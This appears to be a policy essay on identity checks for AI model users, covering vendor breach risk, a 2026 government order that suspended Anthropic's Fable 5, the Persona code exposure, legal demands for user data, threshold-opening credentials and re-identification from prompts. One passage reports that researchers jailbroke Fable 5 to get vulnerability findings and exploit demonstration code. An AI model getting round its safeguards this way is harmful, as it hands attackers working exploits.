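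The specialist is the better choice on average whenever it is less likely to be breached than a typical client, but its worst case is much worse. A larger store also attracts more capable thieves, which could reduce the specialist's advantage. These percentages are invented, and no vendor has published enough information to replace them with real ones.

IDScan shows why nobody should assume that a specialist will be better at protecting records. The company had specialised in checking documents for years, but protecting them takes different skills. Keefner estimates that it had about 120 staff worldwide, while handling more than 22 million scans a month for roughly 4,000 customers. Because those customers all relied on the same company, one intrusion put the records of many of them at risk.

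OpenAI and Anthropic also have less reason to outsource than a start-up does, because both can afford their own strong security teams. Using Persona keeps passports separate from conversations, but because both companies rely on it, a single breach there could affect customers of both.

A specialist can check identities without keeping the documents for long. If the vendor with 100 million records had built them up over 36 months, deleting each one after seven days would leave about 640,000 in the store at any time. An intruder could still copy new records as they arrived, nearly three million a month, until somebody noticed.

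## What governments and companies can compel

A government can order a company to open its identity store, which thieves would have to break into. It can also decide who may use a model, without using the identity records. In June 2026, a single letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer in the world.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday. It barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic objected publicly but complied within hours. Because it could not tell which users were foreign, it cut off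 everyone's access to both models but kept its other models available.

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak (a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards). They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the two sides' differing accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

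Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the order kept very little from attackers. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government has not published the evidence behind its view.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that none had to (S&P Global,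 2026). The export lawyer Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the case for moving that fast, which is that if a jailbreak might give foreigners new hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details later.

The letter's legality is doubtful. A foreign user sends Anthropic a question and gets text back, while the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act in January also suggests that members thought the department lacked power over remote use.

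The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". But Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, because export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might include some.

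No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department could send a similar letter to another company, and its lawyers would have the first letter's success as a guide but no court ruling.

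The order ended in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and had promised to expand the government's early access to its most advanced models. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

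### Why Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners

Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It had been asking a small share of users for identity documents since April, and it said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If 50 million of those people had wanted to prove that they could lawfully use it, checking them at a rate of a million a day would have taken 50 days, compared with the 18 days the order lasted.

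Checking the documents would also have misclassified some users. NDSU's *What is the definition of a US vs. a foreign person?*, a guide for staff at North Dakota State University, explains that export rules count permanent residents and certain protected people as US persons, along with citizens. A French citizen with a green card could therefore have gone on using Fable 5 lawfully, but a passport check would have marked them as foreign. A French student on a visa could not lawfully have gone on using it, but might have passed the check with a genuine American driving licence, because most states' licences do not show citizenship, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out. Anthropic accepts both passports and driving licences, so its existing check could have made both mistakes.

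Many people also reach Claude through another company's software, which sends all its users' requests from one account. Anthropic can identify the software company but usually not the person typing. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised businesses to find out which of their employees, contractors and affiliates were foreign nationals, and whether any internal tool passed their requests to the barred models. The nationality order was addressed to one AI company, but it gave many of that company's customers a reason to collect nationality data too.

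### Would a nationality check have made things better or worse?

The episode can be read as an argument for checking nationality in advance. With reliable records, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans while it argued with the government. The way the order ended gives this reading some support. Anthropic knew who its Mythos 5 partners were, so Lutnick could exempt a list of them by name. Nobody could list Fable 5's users, who had to wait five days longer.

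Such records could instead make orders of this kind easier to give. Cutting off Americans made this order politically difficult for the government. Within eleven days an American customer had sued, and four House members from both parties had written to Lutnick asking for the evidence, the legal basis and the criteria for lifting the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. An order that affected only foreigners would have annoyed fewer voters, so an administration might issue one sooner and leave it in force longer.

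That second reading is a prediction, and some domestic pressure would remain, since Legion has employees in Canada. The lack of a nationality check also did not stop the government from acting in June, although it meant Americans lost more. The two readings are compatible, because a check could reduce what Americans lose from each order while making orders more frequent. Americans might be better or worse off overall. A user in France would lose access with or without the check, so more frequent orders could only leave them worse off.

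Anonymous credentials would keep passports out of the AI company's hands, but they would not solve this problem. If a credential could prove that its holder was a US person, Anthropic could enforce the same order without learning anyone's name, and more cheaply than by checking passports. Control over access depends on which facts users can be made to prove. An issuer worried about such orders could leave nationality out of its credentials, but a government that issues them itself has no reason to.

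It is also unclear how much a nationality filter improves safety. Verfassungsblog's *Banned From the Future* (2026) argues that the danger comes from what a model can do and how someone misuses it, and that a malicious American can misuse it as easily as anyone else. This argument is convincing for ordinary criminals. Foreign intelligence services are a more reasonable target for export controls, but they are also best able to obtain American documents or hire someone who has them.

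### The Persona exposure

In the June case, the government told a company to exclude people. An identity vendor can also check customers against government lists without the customers knowing the vendor exists. A February 2026 dispute over Persona's software showed how little outsiders can find out about such checks.

On 16 February Celeste and two other researchers published an analysis of 2,456 source files that Persona had left readable on a test website. Browsers download a website's code, but companies usually compress it into a form that is hard for people to read. Persona's test site also offered source maps, which are files that restore the original code. According to *Post-incident review*, by Persona's director of security (Harris, 2026), the company took the site down 24 minutes after its security team heard about the analysis.

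The researchers described the site, whose address ended in withpersona-gov.com, as a government-approved system. Persona replied that it was a separate test deployment, outside the environment that assessors had examined for FedRAMP, the US government's security approval for cloud services. Harris added that the domain had never served a federal customer and held no customer data. Celeste accepted that a test system was less serious. Harris admitted that Persona had no clear policy on source maps for test sites and no automatic alert to catch them.

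More importantly, the researchers found an internet address, openai-watchlistdb.withpersona.com, that had been in use since November 2023, about a year and a half before OpenAI announced its identity checks. They also found code to run 269 checks, including comparing selfies with pictures of politicians, and to file reports with FinCEN and FINTRAC, the American and Canadian financial-crime agencies. Some readers concluded that Persona was reporting ChatGPT users to the government.

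Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, denied this in emails to Celeste that he knew she would publish, and supplied a signed statement. He said the OpenAI service compared only names, birth dates and countries, used only public sanctions and warning lists, kept nothing, and contained no code for processing faces. He wrote that banks file the financial-crime reports using their own login details, and that Persona sent nothing to either agency for OpenAI. He said the website code covers every feature Persona sells, while each client switches on only some. He also said that businesses often screen customers who have not yet verified their identity. This would explain the early date, but it also means that OpenAI could have used Persona's software to screen people against sanctions lists long before it asked anyone for a passport.

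Outsiders can confirm only some of this.

| Claim | Made by | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A watchlist service with OpenAI's name on it has run since November 2023 | Researchers | Yes, in public logs of website security certificates |
| Persona's code includes 269 checks and tools for reporting to financial-crime agencies | Researchers | Yes, in archived copies; Persona says these are options for clients |
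| The test site held no customer data | Persona | Only in part; the published findings consist of code |
| The OpenAI service compares three details and stores nothing | Persona | No |
| Persona sends no OpenAI data to financial-crime agencies | Persona | No |
| Persona had no federal contracts in February 2026 | Persona | Largely, in public contract records |

Song's account is plausible, and a chief executive who signs false statements takes a risk. Nothing in the published code contradicts him. But Celeste counted nine of her eighteen questions as unanswered and three as partly answered. One gap is whether police can obtain data on people a client screened and turned away, and what legal process they would need. Song did say that OpenAI keeps verification data for up to a year, within Persona's three-year limit.

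It can be hard to establish even how long a company keeps users' data. Discord had briefly tried Persona for age checks, and Song told Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, that Persona deleted each user's data as soon as the check was finished. But Discord had told users, on a page it later removed, that the data could be kept for up to seven days.

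The exposure matters here mainly because of the features that clients could turn on. Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to report high-risk customers to the government, as banks already do. If Congress imposed a similar duty on AI companies, Persona would not need to build the reporting software, because it already sells it to banks.

### From an account to a name

US authorities have several ways to make a company hand over customer records. Most of the rules are in the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which requires more justification to obtain more private material.

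| Route | Who approves it | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, agency or grand jury, usually without a judge | Name, address, connection times, payment details |
| Court order under the Act | A judge, given specific facts that make the records relevant | Other account records, but not conversations |
| Search warrant | A judge, given probable cause | Conversations as well as account records |
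| National security letter | The FBI, without a judge | Name, address, length of service |
| Foreign demand | Usually a US court, after a treaty request | Depends on the treaty and the offence |

Congress wrote the Act with telephone and early email companies in mind, and courts have not fully settled how it applies to chatbot conversations. It is also unclear how the Act treats a passport image. The image is not on the Act's list of basic details that investigators can get with a subpoena, so they would probably need a judge's order to get it from an AI company. But the Act protects records at companies that carry or store communications for the public. If a court decided that an identity vendor was not such a company, an ordinary subpoena might be enough to get the image from Persona.

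A customer may never learn of a demand for their data. A judge can forbid a company from telling a customer about a warrant, and the FBI can do the same with a national security letter. Only the company can then object, and it has less at stake than the customer whose conversations it hands over.

Foreign police normally ask the US government for help through a treaty process that can take many months. Britain and Australia have agreements that let them send some orders directly to American companies. Other governments can pressure a company's local staff or threaten to block its service. A company with no office or customers in the country can refuse more easily, which is one advantage of Anthropic's decision not to offer Claude in China.

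The data investigators can get also depends on what the company has kept. At a meeting of the Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, academics and rights organisations, the technologist Matt O'Shaughnessy pointed out that AI companies may hold prompts, whole conversations and inferences about users. An AI agent may also have access to someone's email, browsing history and passwords. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports O'Shaughnessy's conclusion that governments can obtain such data only if the company retains it, and can tie it to someone only if the company stores it in a way that identifies the user. An identity check makes it much easier to tie the data to a person.

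The first publicly known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's data came to light in October 2025. An undercover officer was investigating child abuse in an anonymous online chat, where the suspect mentioned prompts he had given ChatGPT. The government asked OpenAI who had typed them. Lawyers call this a reverse search because investigators start with something a person did and look for the person. Abdalla considers the request well scoped and says it helped solve a disturbing case, but warns that authorities could misuse the technique.

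Investigators could use the same method to ask who typed a particular question about getting an abortion or avoiding military service. A match might lead to an email address and a payment card if the account is unverified, but it could lead straight to a passport and an image of the user's face if the account is verified.

Companies also give information to governments without an order. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Rijo notes that the company gave no baseline, so the number does not show whether referrals are rising. In June another AI developer released a new model first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and said it had told the government who they were. The partners were probably organisations that expected some scrutiny, but the developer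 still shared a list of customers that no court had demanded.

### A court can cancel a deletion promise

In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including those that users had deleted. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over its use of their articles and wanted to preserve possible evidence. The duty to keep new chats ended in late September.

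Users lost the benefit of OpenAI's promise to delete their chats because of a copyright dispute between companies, not because the judge suspected them of anything. OpenAI had to store the preserved chats separately, and the order did not itself give the publishers everyone's conversations. But a thief, or police with a warrant, could have obtained chats that should no longer have existed.

A court could issue a similar order for identity documents. Persona's promise to destroy face scans already makes an exception for data that the law requires it to keep. A vendor that runs a million checks a month and deletes records after seven days would hold about 230,000 records at a time. If a court made it keep everything for four and a half months, the length of the OpenAI order, it would hold more than 4.5 million.

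The 2025 order did not cover business customers whose agreements said that OpenAI would store nothing, since there was nothing to preserve. That protection is becoming harder to get for the strongest models. Anthropic concedes that its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 has done it some harm with customers. Such a safety rule gives courts and governments 30 days of material to demand, whatever Anthropic wants to do with it.

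### Bans that follow a person

AI companies can ban users without a court order. People banned by mistake can often open another account with a new email address, even if the rules forbid it. Identity checks meant to stop abusers from doing this also stop these people.

Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The owners of fewer than 4% of them appealed, and about 3% of the appeals succeeded. These low rates could mean that nearly all the bans were right, that many people gave up, or that the reviews were poor. If 1% of the bans were mistakes, the company wrongly closed 14,500 accounts and reopened at most 1,700 of those on appeal. These bans came before Anthropic checked documents. Under a limit of one account per passport, a mistaken ban that isn't reversed could lock a person out permanently.

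A shared blocklist would spread the mistake to other companies. No public evidence shows that AI companies maintain one tied to identity documents, but they already exchange warnings, as when OpenAI gave Anthropic a tip about a repeat offender. OpenAI and Anthropic also use the same vendor, Persona. Anthropic says Persona may use the data only for verification and "to improve their ability to prevent fraud", according to an announcement quoted by Gizmodo. That wording might allow Persona to recognize the face of someone who had caused trouble at another client. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that this happens.

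American banks have long shared similar records through ChexSystems. A bank that closes an account because of unpaid debts or suspected fraud can report the customer to ChexSystems, which other banks check before opening an account. An entry usually lasts five years. Federal law lets people see their file, dispute errors, and learn when a bank has refused them because of it. Even with these rights, someone can spend months trying to correct another person's mistake. The same law may not cover a list of banned AI users.

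A fair appeal would need at least a specific reason for the ban and a reviewer with the power to reverse it. OpenAI's organisation check offers neither. Companies have a reason to be vague, because abusers can learn from a detailed explanation what to change next time. This justifies hiding how a detection system works more than it justifies refusing to tell someone that their passport photo was blurred. The people who lost Claude accounts after verifying with Russian documents had to guess whether their nationality was the reason.

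The more useful these models become, the worse it is to lose access to them. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that companies are becoming gatekeepers for strategically important technology, although their commercial interests do not always match the public's. A security researcher banned by two or three AI companies may be unable to do the same work elsewhere, and the constitutional limits on government power would not help.

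### Whether lawful access is simply the purpose of the check

Supporters of identity checks have a good reply to much of this, which is that the checks exist partly to help investigators find people who misuse a model. Records that no court could obtain would be useless for that. In their view, the system has worked when police with a warrant learn the name of someone who used a chatbot to plan an attack, and government access is part of the reason to keep the records.

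The reply works well when investigators have evidence of a serious crime and a judge's permission to identify one account. It does not cover the June directive, in which the government barred people by nationality and had no suspect, or the 2025 preservation order, which arose from a private lawsuit. It covers a reverse search only if the judge keeps the search narrow.

Someone who shows a passport today is relying on the law, and on the courts and officials who apply it, to stay reasonable in every country whose orders the company obeys, until the vendor deletes the copy. Even a lawful search can lead to people being punished for something that was legal when they typed it.

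The ChatGPT warrant also did not depend on an identity check. OpenAI was not asking ordinary ChatGPT users for passports at the time, so the data it could give investigators came from normal account records. Verified names would help in harder cases, where a suspect has used a false email address and a stolen card. But supporters should count only those cases as a benefit of the identity store, and weigh them against everything else a government or court could use it for.

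Companies cannot promise to refuse valid orders. They can keep less identity data, challenge demands that are too broad, tell customers about orders when the law allows it, and publish how many orders they receive. They could also divide the power to reveal a customer's name among several trustees in different countries, so that no single government could compel enough of them to reveal it.

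## Whether abuse can be traced without a central store of names

A scoped pseudonym, such as 7F3A, lets an AI company ban a customer without learning his name. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) is a draft specification that adds such pseudonyms to BBS credentials. The pseudonym alone does not give the police enough information to arrest the customer, or his victims enough to sue him.

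Threshold opening, in which enough trustees must agree to reveal a name, is the usual answer.

### How trustees open one case

Suppose the trustees are a court registry, a privacy regulator, a university, a bar association and a digital-rights group, and that any three of the five can open a case. They share a secret key that none of them holds in full.

A simpler rule, under which any two of three trustees can recover a secret key, shows how a key can be split. If the key is 7, it can be the starting height, at *x* = 0, of the line 7 + 4*x*. Each trustee receives one of the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. The trustees holding 11 and 15 can work out that the line rises by 4 each step, and go back one step to 7. A trustee who knows only 11 cannot tell which line it came from. To require three trustees, the line is replaced by a curve that takes three points to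 determine. Real systems also use remainder arithmetic so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

Opening a case then works as follows:

1. The trustees publish a joint public key, *K* = *g*ᵏ, where *k* is the secret key they share.
2. The issuer checks a person's passport and assigns a file number. It encrypts the number by choosing a random *r* and computing *A* = *g*ʳ and *B* = file number × *K*ʳ. The pair goes into the credential.
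3. When the person joins an AI company, their phone scrambles the pair again with new random numbers, so that two companies cannot match it. The phone also proves that the pair still contains the file number the issuer signed. Without that proof, a criminal could encrypt nonsense.
4. The company stores the pair next to the code 7F3A but cannot read it. If it finds serious abuse, it sends the pair and the evidence to the trustees.
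5. Each trustee who agrees applies their share of the key to *A*. Any three results combine to give *A*ᵏ, which equals *K*ʳ. Dividing *B* by this leaves the file number.
6. The issuer looks up the file number and gives the name to the police.

The trustees never reassemble the key, so opening one record does not open the others. *VeilAudit* (2025), a design for blockchains, adds a formal vote. The trustees release their results only after someone submits valid evidence and enough trustees approve it.

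This method removes the record that links names to what people typed, but the issuer still needs a list of names to look up the file number. If the issuer deleted that list, tracing would be impossible, whatever the trustees decided.

*VeilFL* (2026) splits the opening into two stages. The system was designed for federated learning, in which many participants train one model without pooling their data. One group of trustees can reveal a tracing code that links a participant's faults to each other. Another group can reveal the participant's identity, but its honest members will help only after a set number of separate faults. The faults stay linked when the participant renews a credential, so renewal does not clear the record. An AI company could use this against spam or repeated fraud. It is poorly suited to biological weapons, because investigators would want a name after one sufficiently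 dangerous request.

### The gain from five trustees, and how to lose it

Suppose each trustee has a 5% chance in any year of being compromised by a hacker, a bribe or a threat. If one trustee held the whole key, there would be a 5% chance each year that someone could open every record. With a rule of three out of five, an attacker has to compromise at least three trustees:

- Exactly three: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.113%
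- Exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.003%
- All five: 0.05⁵ = 0.00003%

The total is about 0.12% a year, or once in roughly 860 years instead of once in 20. Requiring all five trustees to agree would be safer, but a single absent or stubborn trustee could then block a murder investigation. In the table, each trustee also has a 5% chance of failing to respond to a genuine request.

| Rule | Chance per year that attackers can open records | Chance that a genuine request fails |
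|---|---|---|
| One trustee | 5% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 23% |

These figures assume a stolen share is useless after a year. If the shares never change, a patient attacker can collect them one at a time. Over ten years, each trustee would have a 40% chance of having lost a share, and there would be a 32% chance that at least three had, which is not much better than relying on one trustee. Replacing the shares regularly makes the old ones useless, and trustees can do this without changing the public key. With yearly replacement, the ten-year risk would be about 1.2%.

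The calculation also assumes that the trustees fail independently. If all five are in one country, one court can order three of them to cooperate. If that court has a 5% chance each year of issuing an improper order, the total risk returns to slightly more than 5%. Even a 1% chance of a shared failure raises the total from 0.12% to 1.1%. Five trustees who run the same software, or rent servers from the same cloud company, could also all lose their shares to the same intruder.

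Placing no more than two trustees in any country would prevent one government from compelling three of them. It would also slow genuine cases, since the police would always need help from abroad. The mathematics gives no protection once enough trustees collude, and *VeilFL* explicitly excludes a corrupted group of that size from the threats it defends against.

### China's two-agency design for AI agents

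He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a national system in China that uses "split-knowledge binding", which divides knowledge of who owns an AI agent between two government agencies. They are insiders, since He's company owns shares in the venture that operates the system and the other authors work for state bodies involved in it. The paper was written before the public launch, which was planned for the third quarter of 2026, and contains no results from actual use.

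To register an agent, its owner opens an app from the State Information Center, which belongs to China's planning agency. The app sends the owner to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry checks the owner's face and sends the Center a reference number without a name. The Center links that number to each agent the owner registers, without knowing who the owner is. The ministry can match the number to a person but does not know about the agents.

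The agent receives a credential confirming that it has a verified owner. Online services can demand proof of this each time the agent calls them, and they keep the proofs as evidence.

Suppose an agent defrauds a shop. The shop has a record identifying the agent but cannot find out who owns the agent, so it has to go to the authorities. They order the Center to hand over the reference number, then order the ministry to say whose number it is. Only the authority making the two orders sees both the Center's answer and the ministry's.

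This is an improvement on a single database. The ministry holds the names and the Center holds the records of agents, so someone who breaks into only one of them doesn't learn which person is behind which agent. Businesses have no names to leak. Each trace also requires two separate orders, which leave records at two agencies.

Splitting the records between two agencies gives little protection against the state. He and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both agencies and that no technical barrier would stop an improper request. The Ministry of Public Security also runs the police, so in a police investigation the investigators' own ministry already holds the names. The system does not tell people when the authorities have traced them. No oversight body can currently combine the two agencies' logs to check a whole trace, because it would then hold both halves.

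The paper concedes that a threshold scheme would resist abuse better, because an improper request would fail unless enough trustees agreed to it. It adds that a state would probably appoint the trustees, so their independence would depend on politics and law. For example, five trustees chosen by one ministry could be less independent than two rival agencies.

The design is also poor at enforcing bans. If a business blocks an agent, the owner can register another and return unrecognised. The Center can cut off all of one owner's agents, but its rules allow this only at the formal request of authorised government agencies. The authors have not settled which agencies qualify or how an owner could appeal. Giving each owner a scoped pseudonym would let a business enforce its own bans without learning a name, so the weakness comes from this design and not from hiding names in general.

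### Problems that credentials leave in place

Someone still has to inspect each user's passport. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) describes a scheme in which several issuers share a signing key and a set number must cooperate to issue each credential. A thief who steals too few shares of the key cannot forge credentials. The scheme does not protect identity documents, however, and if every issuer insisted on checking the passport separately, there would be more copies to steal.

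A government could also force an issuer to mark a particular person's credential. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, 2025), a draft internet standard, explains how a credential could make its holder traceable even though the proofs themselves are unlinkable. The issuer might use a separate signing key for one user, or put a unique value in a part of the credential that every proof reveals. A journalist with a marked credential would think she was anonymous but be recognisable wherever she used it. Phones can guard against this if their software is built to check that the issuer gives everyone the same key.

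Holders can lend or sell their credentials. Tying a credential to a secure chip prevents copying, and it need not be slow. BBS#, a version of BBS, took around 70 milliseconds on an Android phone's secure chip, according to an announcement carried by the IACR, the international association of cryptologists (2025). But the chip cannot detect who is holding the phone, so a seller can leave it plugged in at a stranger's house. The seller does risk being banned personally, because the company will refuse their code afterwards. That will worry a programmer who needs the model for work more than someone who has never used it.

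Software can also put many people behind one account. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, tested five open-source gateways that pass customers' requests on to OpenAI and Anthropic. By default, none tied each customer to a separate account at the AI company. If a reseller used an anonymous credential in this way, the trustees could complete the opening procedure and identify only the reseller. A central store of passports would also have led only to the reseller, so this problem is no reason to prefer one.

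*PRETTINESS* (2026) offers an alternative to encrypted backups for users who lose their phones. It keeps credentials on a server, protects the user's keys with threshold cryptography, and lets either the user or the issuer revoke a credential. This should make recovery easier, since the credential is not lost with the phone, but the user then depends on another server that can fail. An issuer that can revoke credentials can also lock people out, so users need a formal way to appeal even if the issuer never learns what they do.

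### Recognising people by what they type

Some companies sell a service that removes identifying details a credential doesn't hide, such as the user's network address. The user buys credit, sometimes anonymously, and the company removes these details before passing the prompts to an AI company. This protection is partial because the AI company still reads the prompts.

In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested how much those prompts reveal about who wrote them. They used real conversations from 25,357 users of a general chatbot and 146 users of coding agents. They treated the oldest three quarters of each collection as conversations the AI company could already link to an account, and the newest quarter as anonymous. Software then turned each conversation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and looked for the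 older conversation closest to each anonymous one.

The software correctly linked at least one anonymous conversation to its author for 50–75% of the coding users it had seen before, and for up to about 10% of the general users. The rates for random guessing were no more than 5% and 1%, respectively. The coding result is based on only about 30 returning users, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Rewriting the prompts in a uniform style or replacing names with placeholders made little difference, probably because people keep working on the same subjects.

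At those rates, the software also wrongly matched one in ten users it had never seen (a 10% false acceptance rate). Given 1,000 returning chatbot users and 1,000 newcomers, it would correctly identify about 100 returning users and wrongly match about 100 newcomers. A match is therefore good enough to give an investigator a lead but far too unreliable to justify an arrest.

The method also needs earlier conversations under a known account. Someone who has used a chatbot by name for years and then switches to an anonymous credential is easier to recognise than someone who was anonymous from the start. Even without those earlier conversations, Pham and colleagues could often group one person's anonymous conversations together without knowing whose they were. People who want anonymity for a medical question would be safer with a provider that deletes the conversation than with one that keeps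 it without their name.

The law may rule out anonymity. The proposed US rule for cloud customers would require a foreign customer's name and address, so a credential that proved a fact about an unnamed person would not satisfy it. A credential that proved only nationality could in principle satisfy an order based on nationality, like the one in June 2026. Sanctions rules fall between the two. An issuer could check a customer against the lists and certify the result, but the lists change, so it would have to repeat the check and revoke the credentials of anyone added. An AI company would also want a regulator's assurance that it could rely on the issuer's check.

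### When the mathematics breaks

A credential system relies on a signature scheme instead of a database, and that scheme can also become a single point of failure. If millions of people hold credentials signed with the same scheme, one mathematical discovery could let anyone forge them.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years before the July 2026 attack, and it had reached the third round of a US government competition for new standards. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found the attack, a large improvement on earlier ones, in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography.

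Mythos found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure that HAWK uses. The attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which removed much of its appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it.

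The competition worked as intended, since nobody had deployed HAWK and no one lost anything. The attack does not carry over to BBS, which relies on different mathematics. Still, a government choosing a signature scheme for every citizen's phone should assume that a flaw could be found faster than it could replace the credentials. Security proofs give only limited assurance. *Tight Security for BBS Signatures* (2026) refines the proof that breaking BBS would require solving a mathematical problem believed to be hard, but nobody has proved that it is.

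An attacker who broke BBS could work out the issuer's secret key and sign credentials for people who do not exist. A banned user could then return under a new code name every minute. Until the issuer moved to another scheme, AI companies would have to either accept forged credentials or refuse everyone. Issuers could prepare by signing each credential in two ways that rest on different mathematics, but this would make proofs larger and slower.

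Past users would stay hidden, as they would with Chaum's blind signatures but not if a passport database were stolen. A BBS proof contains enough fresh randomness that every possible set of hidden facts fits it equally well, so no one can work out the real ones from the proof. Looker notes that this holds even against someone with unlimited computing power and the issuer's secret key, a property cryptographers call everlasting privacy.

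Threshold opening weakens that protection because the encrypted file number contains the user's identity. A thief can copy it today and wait for a way to decrypt it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, treats the move to quantum-resistant encryption as urgent for this kind of reason. It considers the move to new signatures less urgent because a forger has to attack in real time. Code names can be similarly vulnerable if a scheme computes them with mathematics that a quantum computer can reverse, since an attacker could then recover a user's secret and match that user's code names at different companies. A system with threshold opening should therefore use quantum-resistant encryption from the start, and the AI company should delete encrypted file numbers once they are too old to be useful.

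### Five designs compared

The table assumes that each system works as intended and that the AI company keeps ordinary logs. "Government wallet" means the EU's current design, without zero-knowledge proofs.

| Design | Breach | Insider | Compelled disclosure | Evasion | Lock-out | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central store | Exposes everyone's documents | One employee may be enough | One order gets name and documents | Bought or borrowed identity | No accepted document; lasting mistaken bans | Fast |
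| Vendor with fast deletion | Exposes recent checks and new arrivals | Can copy documents before deletion | Little left, unless a court stops deletion | As above; banned users can return if nothing is kept | No accepted document | Weak after deletion |
| Government wallet | State records and whatever facts the user showed | Officials can misuse records | State and provider can match their records | Borrowed phone | No wallet, or the state revokes it | Possible if both cooperate |
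| Anonymous credential | Issuer's names, with no link to use | Issuer's staff cannot see use | Provider can give only a code and logs | Borrowed phone; several issuers | Lost phone, or the issuer refuses | No name from the credential |
| Credential with threshold opening | As above, plus encrypted file numbers | Enough trustees must collude | Orders must reach enough trustees and the issuer | As above | As above | Slower; finds the holder |

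All five designs are vulnerable to evasion. A person who rents out an identity will defeat a passport check and a zero-knowledge proof alike, so a government that prefers a central store because it expects to catch professionals is mistaken. The advantage of a central store is speed. An investigator can get a name the same afternoon, while three trustees in different countries might take weeks to provide one. Since the company can suspend the account immediately under any design that lets it recognise the user, the delay matters mainly when the police need to find someone before that person acts elsewhere.

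Fast deletion is less ambitious than the cryptographic methods, but a company could adopt it immediately because it requires no new wallet, issuer or standard. It greatly reduces what a thief can take in a brief breach. It is probably the best available choice for a company that has no use for names months later.

### Matching the design to the risk

A company rarely needs to know the name of someone using an ordinary chatbot. It mostly needs to limit how much each person uses and, in some places, to know that the user is an adult. *STAR* (2026) describes a way to cap each user's requests without tracking the user, and suggests it for uses such as AI services that handle health questions. It relies on a protected area inside a processor, so users have to trust the chip's maker. Threshold opening would be excessive for ordinary chatbot use, because it would create an encrypted identity for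 every user in order to trace a few whom the police could often find through payment records or a network address.

Threshold opening is a better fit for powerful hacking tools, particularly when an individual applies without an employer. An issuer could check the person's identity and qualifications, and the AI company could see a stable code name and proof that the holder had passed. If the holder attacked a hospital, the company would suspend the code name and ask the trustees for the holder's name. The company would need to keep logs and decide in advance what is serious enough to open a case.

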